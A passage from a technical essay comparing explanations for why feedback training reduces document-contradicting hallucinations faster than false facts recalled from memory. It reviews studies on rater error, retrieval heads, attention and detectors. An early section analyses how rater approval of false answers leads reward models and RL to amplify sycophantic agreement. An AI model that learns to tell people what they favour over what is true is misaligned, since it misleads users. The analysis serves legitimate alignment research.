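If the false answer has no special appeal, *b* is one half and the formula becomes (1 + *d*)/2, which is above one half whenever raters detect any errors at all. When raters miss an error, they favour the true answer as often as the false one, so their misses cancel out over many comparisons. Misses still slow learning, because the number of comparisons needed to see the remaining preference for truth grows roughly as 1/*d*². If detection falls from one error in three to one in five, close to the crowdworkers' figures for the default tone, training needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons.

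Systematic approval can make the false answer win most comparisons. This happens when *b* is greater than 1/[2(1 − *d*)], which is 75 percent when raters detect a third of errors and 62.5 percent when they detect a fifth. If *b* is 70 percent for both kinds of error, the true answer wins 53 percent of comparisons at the higher detection rate but only 44 percent at the lower one. Training would then discourage the error that raters detect more often and teach the other, even though the detection rates differ only slightly. The verifiability view is therefore compatible with the finding that raters check summaries badly, provided that they check facts somewhat worse and that false facts are appealing enough.

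More data does not help in the second case. In 100 comparisons, the true answer would win about 44, give or take 5, so chance could hide the raters' preference. In 10,000 comparisons, it would win 44 percent, give or take half a percentage point, and the reward model would almost certainly learn that raters prefer the false answer. It would score the false answer higher by log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Reinforcement learning can then magnify this gap. If training reached the optimum of the formula given earlier, with a penalty strength β of 0.1, it would multiply the odds of the false answer over the true one by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11.

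Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version of this result for users who state a false belief. Even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits raters' choices will favour agreeing with the belief if raters favour agreement on average, measured in log-odds. They also used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts that state a false belief. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When they generated several new answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. One possible cause, they suggest, is that some raters share the user's misconception and therefore prefer the false answer.

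Experiments with deliberately corrupted data support the claim that random mistakes are less dangerous. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained with a quarter of their labels randomised scored 80 percent on a standard test where guessing gives 50. They scored 72 percent with three quarters of the labels randomised and 53 percent with all of them randomised. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) likewise found that reward models tolerate flipped labels up to a point. However, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that language models trained on noisy data can be highly sensitive to the noise rate, so random mistakes are not harmless.

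Real rater mistakes are probably a mixture of random slips and systematic errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of human comparisons, are noisy, and argues that such noise depends on the prompt, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous ones. Systematic errors matter because a model can learn them. It can imitate a rule such as "approve confident answers" much more easily than a rater's random slips. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied strong models that learn from weaker supervisors, found that the structure of a supervisor's mistakes matters as well as their number.

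Checks on rater agreement may miss the harmful mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters under shared stress, a source of bias that they propose but have not yet measured. If conditions bias all raters in the same direction, their choices agree and the data look clean. The same would be true of raters who all believed a popular myth. High agreement on factual questions is reassuring only when the raters had evidence, as the annotators for *Halluscoring 2026* did.

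### What the view predicts

If the evidence available to the checker explains the uneven reduction, giving raters the means to check facts should make open-domain errors fall as far as closed-domain ones. A search engine may not be enough for a fair test, since raters with search still misjudged about a quarter of Gemini's sentences. The raters would need to detect both kinds of error equally often, perhaps with verified answers. Abstaining could also produce the predicted result, since the prediction concerns false statements rather than knowledge. Researchers have trained models with time-limited raters and with automatic fact-checkers, and those experiments bear directly on the prediction.

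Conversely, on the verifiability view, training on comparisons by raters who cannot see the source should leave source-contradicting errors about as common as before. Suppose the model still reads the Lisbon article but the rater sees only the summary. The rater has no reason to mark down "A museum in Geneva", and may prefer it if it reads well. The test would have to leave the demonstrations unchanged, since InstructGPT's closed-domain errors fell sharply at the demonstration stage. On the mechanism view, these errors could still fall if something else in the training taught the model to use the document.

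The view also predicts differences among closed-domain errors. They should persist more in summaries of long documents than of short ones, because raters miss more of them when the document is long. And if the low agreement on source-contradicting errors in news summaries arises because these errors are hard to see, feedback training should reduce unsupported additions more than contradictions, even though the model has the whole document in both cases.

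## The view that the two errors are different failures

The mechanism view starts from the model instead of the rater. Its basic assumption, as *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* puts it, is that different types of hallucination often have distinct underlying mechanisms and so need different remedies. Researchers have defended parts of the view separately. Put together, the argument is:

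1. In a closed-domain task, the right answer is in the prompt.
2. A pretrained model already has the components it needs to carry that answer into its output.
3. A small amount of further training can make the model use those components more reliably.
4. If a fact is absent from the weights, rewarding or penalising the model's outputs cannot supply it.
5. The two kinds of error would therefore fall at different rates even if every rater judged perfectly.

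The claim that the answer is in the prompt is true almost by definition, but the claims about components, light training and missing facts need evidence.

### Components for reading a document

Retrieval heads are the best evidence that pretraining already equips a model to read. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid an unrelated sentence in a long text and asked models about it. They scored each attention head by the share of the hidden sentence it copied into the answer. Across four model families, only about 3 to 6 percent of heads copied more than a tenth of the sentence.

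Those heads were already present in the pretrained models. Later training, which in some cases included human feedback, barely changed them. The scores of a model's heads before and after this training had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between models from different families. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) partly supports this finding in small models. A further round of pretraining kept every existing retrieval head but raised the average number from 5.0 to 6.3 in one design and from 4 to 7 in another. InstructGPT's nearly unchanged scores on reading tests are also consistent with the heads changing little in later training.

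However, having the answer in the prompt is not always enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts. One difficulty is that it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, reliably got the count right by spelling the word first. The premise about existing components is therefore better supported for copying a name from an article than for tasks that require working something out from the text.

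### What light training can change

A model can also have retrieval heads that don't activate when needed. In tests by Wu and colleagues, when models made something up instead of finding the hidden sentence, their retrieval heads were inactive or only partly active. Training might then help by making the model use the document more consistently, without improving its ability to read it.

This fits OpenAI's suggestion that feedback training "unlocks" existing abilities. The suggestion was an interpretation, not an experimental result, but closed-domain errors fell sharply after training on demonstrations alone, which supports it.

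But the same reasoning applies to recall failures, so on this view they belong with closed-domain errors. To explain why open-domain errors fell more slowly, a defender must also claim either that many of them are knowledge-gap errors or that recall failures are harder to fix than misreadings.

### Why rewards rarely supply a missing fact

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays to illustrate what they call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Knowing a million other birthdays would not help a model work out the schoolteacher's. Ignoring leap years, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

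A sentence in the training data that gives the date supplies log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits of information. A reward that only marks a guess as right or wrong supplies far less. If the model guesses at random, so that each guess has a chance *p* = 1/365 of being right, the average information per guess is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) ≈ 0.027 bits

That is about 300 times less than the sentence supplies. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the general point that a reward gives on the order of one bit per answer, regardless of length, while the information in supervised training grows with the number of tokens.

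Many rewards would carry no information. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. With 32 random guesses at a birthday, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (364/365)³², or about 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of cases, every guess scores zero, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

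"Cannot" is still too strong for the premise. If training returned to the same question often enough, the model would eventually guess the date and the reward would reinforce that answer. If a question has only two possible answers, a single reward identifies the right one. But the model would learn only the facts it was trained on, not facts about another schoolteacher. A more defensible premise is that rewards supply missing facts very inefficiently for the training questions and cannot supply arbitrary facts outside them.

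Inefficient rewards can still change behaviour a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning provides few bits, but that all of them concern success at the task. A model may need few bits to learn to keep to the document, because the same rule applies to every document, whereas it has to learn missing facts one by one. Learning a million unknown birthdays would take about 8.5 million bits. Thinking Machines estimates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, received 5.3 million bits from all its reinforcement learning.

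### Training with an accurate fact-checker

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, came close to testing what happens when a checker judges facts almost perfectly. They trained models from three families to answer short factual questions from memory, without writing out any reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. The checker was a larger model with access to the correct answers. In a sample of 200 outputs, it agreed with human annotators 92 percent of the time and never accepted an answer they rejected. The researchers also removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions.

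The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of their tests. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google, and SimpleQA is a much harder set.

| Model | Natural Questions: before | Natural Questions: after | SimpleQA: before | SimpleQA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 46.4 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8 | 36.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4 | 34.1 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

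The share of failed questions fell by 16 to 23 percent on Natural Questions but hardly changed on SimpleQA, probably because the models rarely produced a correct answer there for training to reward.

The gains on Natural Questions seem to come from better recall rather than new facts. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the models. Training fixed about half of the failures on questions where the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times in those samples, but only 6 to 13 percent where it never appeared. With 256 attempts, the original models could also usually produce the facts that training made accessible.

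This supports both the premise about missing facts and the verifiability view, because many open-domain errors were evidently recall failures and an accurate checker reduced them. A model may store a fact even if it never appears in 128 answers, so a recall failure is easy to mistake for a knowledge gap. However, more than half of the Natural Questions answers were still wrong after training, and raters' ignorance cannot explain those errors because no human rater took part.

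Yang and colleagues did not measure closed-domain errors in the experiment, so they could not compare how fast the two kinds of error fall. They also did not reward abstention, and doing so might have reduced false statements much further without improving recall.

Recall failures may be harder to repair than misreadings. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, trained a Qwen3 8B model on facts it had probably never seen, then tested it on unrelated facts that were common in a large text collection but that the model had failed to produce. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on these from 0 to 10.1 percent. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same training questions raised its accuracy to only 0.96 percent.

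The training facts could not have supplied the test answers, so rewards must have improved the model's access to knowledge it already had. But the model still could not recall about 90 percent of the common facts. It may never have stored some of them, since models do not learn every fact that is common in a text collection. If it did store most of them, open-domain errors can persist even when the fact is in the weights and the checker is accurate. Imitation was also nearly useless here, while it removed most of InstructGPT's closed-domain errors. The models and tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but one would expect this contrast if it is easier to teach a model to use a document than to recall a fact.

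### Checking by the system instead of the rater

A well-known argument for treating the two errors differently also depends on whether outputs can be checked. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on how often certain pretrained models must make up facts such as birthdays. They found no clear statistical argument that closed-domain errors must occur as well. They reason that anyone who can check outputs against the source can filter out those that fail. They describe GPT-4's larger closed-domain improvement as consistent with this.

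Their argument does not require a human rater. A program could generate several summaries of the Lisbon article, compare each with the article, and discard any that put the museum in Geneva. Because this filter runs after training, raters' time and attention would not limit it. But the argument still depends on verifiability, since closed-domain errors are avoidable only because the system can check for them. It also shows only that these errors are avoidable in principle, not that feedback training avoids them. A real filter would miss some errors, as human raters do.

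The two views become nearly the same when a model checks its own answers, and a result from Kalai and colleagues helps explain why. They prove that a pretrained model generates errors at least about twice as often as it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid using its own probabilities. The bound includes correction terms, which are small when each question has many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A model that cannot tell a right birthday from a wrong one will therefore tend to produce wrong ones. The verifiability view is a distinct explanation only if the checker is separate from the model, or at least has information that the model lacked when it answered.

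### A common cause

Putting the source in the prompt makes both the rater's check and the model's task easier. It also makes training data easier to produce, as in OpenAI's self-checking loop for GPT-4. Because the source produces all the factors that the two views cite, comparing the two error rates cannot show which view is right. Closed-domain errors could fall faster even if either the raters' ability to check or the model's access to the answer had no effect.

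To separate the explanations, researchers need to change what the checker can detect while keeping the model's information the same, or the reverse, which gives four cases.

| | Checker can detect the error | Checker cannot detect the error |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the answer | Summary of a short article that the rater can also read | Summary of an article that the rater cannot see |
| Model lacks the answer | Unknown birthday, with the verified date given to the rater | Unknown birthday, with no way for the rater to look it up |

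OpenAI's figures mostly compare errors in short summaries with errors about facts that raters would struggle to check, so the kind of failure and the rater's ability to check change together. On the verifiability view, errors should fall wherever the checker can detect them, whether or not the model has the answer, while on the mechanism view they should fall wherever the model has the answer, even if the checker can't detect them.

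Both views can be partly right, and other causes may matter too. Some errors can occur even if raters make no mistakes. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. Demonstrations can strengthen this habit if contractors write answers containing facts the model hasn't learned, because the model then learns to give details it cannot recall. Even a model with perfectly calibrated confidence that answered only when it was at least 90 percent confident would be wrong in up to a tenth of its answers.

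### Predictions about ablation, scale and perfect checkers

If the two errors are different failures, ablation of the retrieval heads should damage a model's ability to use documents but leave its recall of facts largely intact. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives a way to measure this:

dissociation score = proportional loss in reading − proportional loss in recall

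A score of 1 means that the ablation destroyed reading without affecting recall, and a score of 0 means that it damaged both equally. In that study, ablating the heads severely reduced the model's ability to retrieve information from the prompt but left recall nearly unchanged. The strong form of the mechanism view requires such a result, but the result does not prove that the view explains the error trends. Reading and recall could depend on different components and still improve at rates set by what raters can check.

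The view also predicts that larger models will make fewer knowledge-gap errors, even with the same raters, because they can store more facts. Yang and colleagues report that, before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 models answered 21.4 percent of Natural Questions items correctly at 7 billion parameters and 34.6 percent at 72 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model to 34.1 percent, so better recall can raise accuracy almost as much as a tenfold increase in size. Errors in copying details from short documents should depend less on scale once a model has working retrieval heads. Performance on closed-domain tasks that require calculation or long chains of inference could keep improving as models grow.

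This view predicts that even with perfect checkers for both kinds of error, closed-domain errors would fall further than false statements about the world. Recall failures should fall partway, and knowledge-gap errors on new questions should persist unless the model learns to abstain. If false statements about the world fell as far as closed-domain errors without a rise in abstention, the view would be wrong about the cause of the difference.

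## How a model comes to contradict a document it has been given

On the mechanism view, a model that contradicts a document has failed to use an answer that was in its prompt. Researchers have proposed four ways this can happen: attention drifts to the model's own words, retrieval heads miss the answer, stored knowledge overrides the text, and attention spreads too thin or settles on the wrong words. Most of the evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The experiments require access to a model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models do not release.

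### From the article to the next word

Suppose a model is summarising the Lisbon article and has written "A museum in". The next word should be "Lisbon". For simplicity, we treat each city name as one token.

The model represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, describe the process in roughly these steps:

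1. Early layers add context to each token. The vector for "Lisbon" comes to include the information that this is a city and that the museum is there. The vector for "Geneva" links that city to the auction.
2. At the word "in", a retrieval head compares the current vector with the vectors of all earlier tokens. Each token gets an attention weight according to how well it matches, and the weights add up to 1.
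3. The head takes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and adds it to the vector at "in". If the head is one that copies, this makes the model more likely to write the words with the most weight.
4. Feed-forward layers respond to the combined vector by adding associations that the model learned in pretraining, such as the one between Marie Curie and Paris.
5. The model turns the final vector into a score for every word it knows, and the scores into probabilities.

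In symbols, what a head adds at the current position is

Σⱼ *a*ⱼ (*x*ⱼ*W*)

where *a*ⱼ is the attention weight on token *j*, *x*ⱼ is that token's vector, and *W* is a table of learned numbers that determines what the head passes on. The weights settle where the head reads from, and *W* settles what it carries away.

Because all components add to the same vector, a word's score is approximately the sum of their contributions. The table below uses invented numbers for one attention head and for all the feed-forward layers combined. The head adds 5 times its attention weight on a word to that word's score, so a weight of 0.7 on "Lisbon" adds 3.5. The feed-forward layers add 0.5 to "Lisbon", 1 to "Geneva" and 2 to "Paris". A word's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score.

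| What happens | Weight on Lisbon / Geneva | Scores: Lisbon / Geneva / Paris | Probabilities: Lisbon / Geneva / Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head reads the right city | 0.7 / 0.2 | 4.0 / 2.0 / 2.0 | 79% / 11% / 11% |
| The head reads the wrong city | 0.2 / 0.7 | 1.5 / 4.5 / 2.0 | 4% / 88% / 7% |
| The head reads neither | 0.1 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 1.5 / 2.0 | 19% / 31% / 51% |
| Stored associations are three times as strong | 0.7 / 0.2 | 5.0 / 4.0 / 6.0 | 24% / 9% / 67% |

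The last three rows all show source-contradicting errors, but with different causes. In the last row, the head's attention is the same as in the correct case, and the error arises only when the model combines what it has read with what it has stored. A real model has hundreds of heads and dozens of layers, so several of these failures can occur together.

### Attention drifts to the model's own words

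The longer an answer gets, the more of its own words a model can attend to. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed that closed-domain errors become more likely when the model attends less to the document and more to what it has just written. For each head and each new token, they calculated

lookback ratio = *A*(context) / [*A*(context) + *A*(new)]

where *A*(context) is the average attention weight on a token of the supplied text, and *A*(new) is the average weight on a token the model has generated.

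Suppose the document has 40 tokens and the summary so far has 8. If a head puts 60 percent of its weight on the document, each document token gets 0.015 on average and each summary token gets 0.05. The ratio is 0.015/0.065, or 0.23. If the document's share drops to 30 percent, the ratio falls to 0.08. The ratio also depends on length. With a document of 400 tokens and the original 60 percent share, it is 0.03, so a low ratio does not by itself mean that the head puts little weight on the document.

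Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the parts that the documents did not support, and found errors in about half of the summaries and a third of the answers. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the unsupported parts from the lookback ratios of all 1,024 of Llama's attention heads.

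A detector's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random faithful passage above a random hallucinated one, so guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained on the question-answering data scored 91.2% on new answers and 85.3% on summaries when the start and end of each passage were already marked. When it had to judge successive windows of eight tokens instead, it scored 87.1% on answers and 66.1% on summaries.

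The errors occurred without anyone tampering with the model, but the evidence is a correlation. Drift may cause the errors or result from them. Once a model starts writing about something that isn't in the document, the document contains little for it to attend to. This reverse explanation is most plausible for unsupported additions, and the study did not report contradictions separately.

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to guide the model's writing. The model generated eight candidates for each next stretch of text and kept the one the classifier rated best. This raised the share of error-free summaries on another news dataset from 49.0 to 58.6 percent. But the method chose among texts without changing the model's attention, so the result does not establish the direction of causation between attention and errors.

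Later studies found the detector less reliable. In *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), the detector had the lowest scores of the methods compared on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Hallucinated tokens are rare, and the classifier had mostly learned to label everything as faithful. It also did worse on long inputs, which might be expected because its ratio shrinks as documents grow.

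The detector also transfers poorly to unfamiliar models. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. Its average AUROC was 51.5, close to the 50 expected from guessing. For one hallucinated word, they also compared the ratio at each head of Llama-2-7B with the ratio at the same position in Mistral-7B and found essentially no correlation (0.04). Chuang and colleagues had better results moving the detector from a 7-billion to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with scores of 73.5 to 80.6 on marked passages. However, those models belong to the same family, and the researchers had first fitted a mapping between the two models' heads.

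Poor transfer does not refute the drift hypothesis, because heads in the same position can have different functions in different models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues built a detector that makes no assumption about which heads correspond, and it averaged 69.4 on unfamiliar models, and 65.6 without information about how probable each word was. Attention therefore carries a modest signal of closed-domain errors that is shared across models.

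It is less clear that the signal is drift. *AggTruth* (2025) proposes a detector that uses only attention to the supplied passage. The method in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* uses only attention within the output, yet it beat the lookback ratio on summaries. If attention within the output is informative on its own, the signal may not be the balance between document and output.

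### Retrieval heads miss the answer

The evidence on retrieval heads is stronger because researchers have switched them off. Wu and colleagues, who discovered these heads in 2024, counted a head as copying a token when the head gave the most attention to a token in the hidden sentence and the model wrote that same token. They then masked the heads that copied most often and repeated the test. With 50 heads masked, about 5 percent of the total, every model they tested scored below 50 percent. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less.

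In one test, the hidden sentence said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With a few of the strongest heads masked, the model gave an incomplete answer that mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, an answer that contradicts the text but is fluent and plausible enough that a reader without the text would not suspect it.

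In a version of Llama 2 7B adapted for long texts, 12 heads copied from the hidden sentence in every test, whatever its subject. Weaker heads responded only to particular phrases, such as the one about the park. The partial answers occur because the weaker heads recover only fragments when the strong ones are missing.

Wu and colleagues also tested masking on a more realistic task, in which the model answered questions that GPT-4 had written about recent news articles. The model could not have seen these articles in training. Masking the retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered its score for matching the correct answers by up to 23.1 percent. The loss is large but far from total, so either other heads help with ordinary documents or the model can often guess.

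These experiments show that the heads are necessary for finding a sentence in a long text. But the researchers caused the errors by damaging the model, and an undamaged model might go wrong for other reasons. Their observations of undamaged models are consistent with the experiments but only correlational. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which often receives attention weight that isn't needed elsewhere (third row of the table above). When it answered with irrelevant material from the text, the heads were active but attended to the wrong section (second row).

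*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) repeated the masking experiment on newer models. The hidden sentence gave a passphrase of five random characters, so the model could not have known or guessed it. Masking 87 heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 100 percent to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same contrast.

The replication also found a weakness in how researchers identify the heads. A stricter method, which scored heads by their attention while the model wrote out the answer, selected a set that overlapped with the original by 47 percent in OLMo-2 and by only 22 percent in Qwen2.5. It is therefore well established that a small group of heads performs this function, but less certain which heads belong to the group.

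A head can also fail when only part of it is disabled. Models track word order by rotating parts of the vectors that heads compare. Some parts rotate quickly from one token to the next and others slowly, and the slow ones help to tell distant positions apart. When Bayram disabled the slowest quarter of these parts in the retrieval heads, accuracy fell from 100 to 18 percent. Disabling a random quarter left it at 98 percent. The direction of the effect was the same in all five models tested. The effect also grew with the length of the text, as one would expect.

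### Stored knowledge overrides the text

In the last row of the table, the model reads the article correctly and still writes "Paris". Sun and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat using RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which human annotators marked statements that contradict the supplied documents or go beyond them. The outputs include summaries, answers to questions and texts written from data, and their errors occurred naturally.

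The researchers measured the model's use of the document and its use of stored knowledge separately. For the document, they took the 10% of its tokens that an attention head weighted most heavily and measured how similar in meaning these were to the word the model wrote. For stored knowledge, they compared the model's provisional prediction of the next word before and after each feed-forward layer to measure how much the layer had changed it.

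Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had lower document scores in hallucinated responses than in truthful ones. The heads most closely associated with errors also tended to be those that copy, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 depending on the measure. The later feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues concluded that these errors occur when copying heads contribute too little and feed-forward layers too much.

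The second measure is harder to interpret than the first. A feed-forward layer can change a prediction for reasons such as grammar or style, so a large change need not mean that the layer has supplied a fact. The large change could also result from little information arriving from the document, since other components will then determine more of the prediction.

To test for causation, the researchers scrambled the attention of 32 copying heads and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes lowered the probability the model assigned to truthful responses, and lowered it more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers did. This confirms that the components matter for faithful answers. But both changes were drastic, and the test used responses that had been truthful, so the experiment does not show that smaller versions of the same faults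 cause natural errors.

In a gentler intervention, Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers as the model wrote, whenever the two measures suggested that an error was likely. GPT-4o judged the results more truthful on balance than the model's normal output, though the researchers describe the reduction in errors as limited.

A follow-up check gives their best evidence for telling the four failures apart. They divided each document into short passages, found the one that received the most attention while the model was writing a hallucinated statement, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage revealed the conflict. It did in 77.5 percent of cases, so the model had usually attended to the right part of the document and lost the information afterwards. If this is typical, missed answers and drifting attention account for only a minority of contradictions.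 However, the estimate depends on one small model from 2023 and an automatic judge, and nobody appears to have repeated the check on a current model.

Follow-up work has supported the correlation more strongly than it has supported ReDeEP, the detector that Sun and colleagues built on it. *InterpDetect* (2025) used the same two measures and again found that hallucinated responses drew less on the supplied text. Every attention head showed the expected relationship. But *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that ReDeEP needed new settings for each dataset, and that simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity often did as well or better. The paper suggests that such detectors learn the peculiarities of a dataset instead of a general sign of hallucination.

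A training experiment offers some independent support. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared six models answering 839 questions from RAGTruth and found that those that copied more of their wording from the document made fewer errors. They then used 365 examples to train models to prefer answers that quote the document heavily. On a test whose passages deliberately contradict well-known facts, their version of Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.2 percent for the best competing method, which was trained on 18,000 examples.

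Long and colleagues compared the model's internal states before and after training and found that its representation of the document had hardly changed, but it relied less on stored knowledge. This is the expected result if the original model could already read the passages but its stored knowledge was overriding them. The result also fits the mechanism view's claim that a little training can make a model use a document it can already read. It does not count against the verifiability view, because the automatic judges that ranked the training answers could compare them with the documents.

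### Attention spreads thin or settles on the wrong words

*PRISM*, by a different team with similar names (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), links errors to two patterns of attention. It is mainly a benchmark of 9,448 questions on which the researchers tested 24 models, but they also examined attention in some examples.

In the first pattern, the prompt contains evidence that contradicts something the model has stored. Attention spreads over general words, such as the names of people and places, without concentrating on the words that state the disputed fact. The model then answers from memory. In the Lisbon article, many words would each receive a little weight, and "Lisbon" would never receive enough to outweigh "Paris".

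In the second pattern, attention concentrates on misleading words. For example, when a passage stated that Albert Einstein was born in Paris, Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, gave the correct birthplace, Ulm, in its reasoning but answered from the passage. That answer agrees with the document, so it is not a source-contradicting error, and only the first pattern is relevant to how models contradict their sources.

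The evidence for that pattern is thin. *PRISM* presents example attention maps but does not measure how often diffuse attention accompanies errors, and the researchers did not test whether concentrating attention would correct them. They wrote the prompts to create conflicts, although the models generated the responses.

Diffuse attention is also common when models answer correctly. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) compared correct answers that models gave with and without a supplied document. Attention was more spread out with the document, partly because a longer prompt has more tokens to attend to. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 6.6 bits when attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens and 10 bits when it is spread evenly over 1,000. *PRISM* itself reports that four models spread their attention slightly more widely when they refused to answer than when they answered,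 and interprets this as a sign of more careful checking. Spread alone therefore cannot identify a failure, which depends on whether the words that contain the answer get enough weight.

In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this directly on natural errors. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer, and examined the questions it could answer when given that document alone. When the model also succeeded with all 20 documents, the most relevant attention head gave 29 percent of its attention to the right document and 12.5 percent to the most distracting one. When the model failed, the right document received 10.6 percent, less than the 20.2 percent that went to the most distracting one.

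The researchers next changed the attention of the 20 most relevant heads. In each head, they replaced the share *p* of attention weight on the right document with *p* raised to the power τ. With τ = 0.1, a share of 10 percent becomes 79 percent.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 20 documents, normal attention | 59% |
| 20 documents, more attention to the right one | 91.6% |
| 20 documents, less attention to the right one | 32.0% |
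| Only the right document | 84.7% |
| Only the 19 other documents | 27.6% |

Suppressing attention to the right document was almost as harmful as removing the document. Changing a few random attention heads barely helped. These results are the best evidence that too little attention to the right text can produce wrong answers and that more attention can correct them.

But the repair does not prove that misplaced attention caused every error. The model with boosted attention did better than the model given only the right document, so the boost must have fixed some errors that distraction did not cause, perhaps by helping the document outweigh stored knowledge. The boost also gave the model a hint, since the researchers had to know which document held the answer. When they instead trained a general adjustment that did not require knowing this, accuracy rose only from 59.4 to 67.1 percent. The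 extra attention came mostly from the first token, not the distracting documents, which suggests that the model had unused attention.

The task also differs from summarising one short article. An answer taken from the wrong document may contradict the right one but still be faithful to the text it came from. Misplaced attention probably matters more when a model has to search a large collection than it does for the Lisbon article, where the model has few wrong passages to attend to.

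### How far to trust attention weights

Three of the four explanations rely on attention weights as a record of what the model used, but that record is imperfect. The formula for a head's output shows that a head can give a token a large weight and pass on little of its content, as happens when heads put their weight on the first token. Later components can also outweigh the content that a head does pass on. Sun and colleagues suggest that some heads may suppress what others have copied, which could explain why the model so often attended to the right passage and still contradicted it.

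Small attention weights can mislead too. Early layers may already have moved the museum's location, Lisbon, into the vector for "museum". A later head could then get the city from that vector and give no weight to "Lisbon". A low weight on one word is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it, but low weights across the whole document are stronger evidence.

A more reliable method is to change what a head carries while leaving the text unchanged. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this for heads that appear to copy names. In the museum example, this would mean replacing the information the head takes from "Lisbon" with information for "Madrid". If the head then raises the score of "Madrid", it carries the name from that position. In the study, the heads' contribution followed the substituted name. The study also warns that a head's output can look like copying without driving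 the model's behaviour. For the same reason, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks heads by what they contribute to the next word.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that attention affects a model's answers, since changing it changed them. High attention weights on a passage show that the model could have used it, but only an intervention can show that it did. By that standard, there is good evidence that missing or misplaced attention can cause errors. The evidence is weaker that it causes most contradictions of short documents, where the 77.5 percent figure points to a failure at a later stage.

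If the model usually reads the right passage but then relies on its stored knowledge instead, feedback training can reduce source-contradicting errors by making the model rely more on the document, even though it barely changes the retrieval heads. The errors would also be most common where a document disagrees with what the model learned in pretraining. Raters are probably most likely to miss these contradictions, because a summary that replaces an unusual fact with a familiar one looks right to anyone who doesn't check the source.

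## How a model comes to state a false fact from memory

A false answer from memory can be a knowledge-gap error or a recall failure. Feedback training is much more likely to fix recall failures, so how well each view explains the uneven reduction depends partly on which kind of error is more common.

### From a name to a fact

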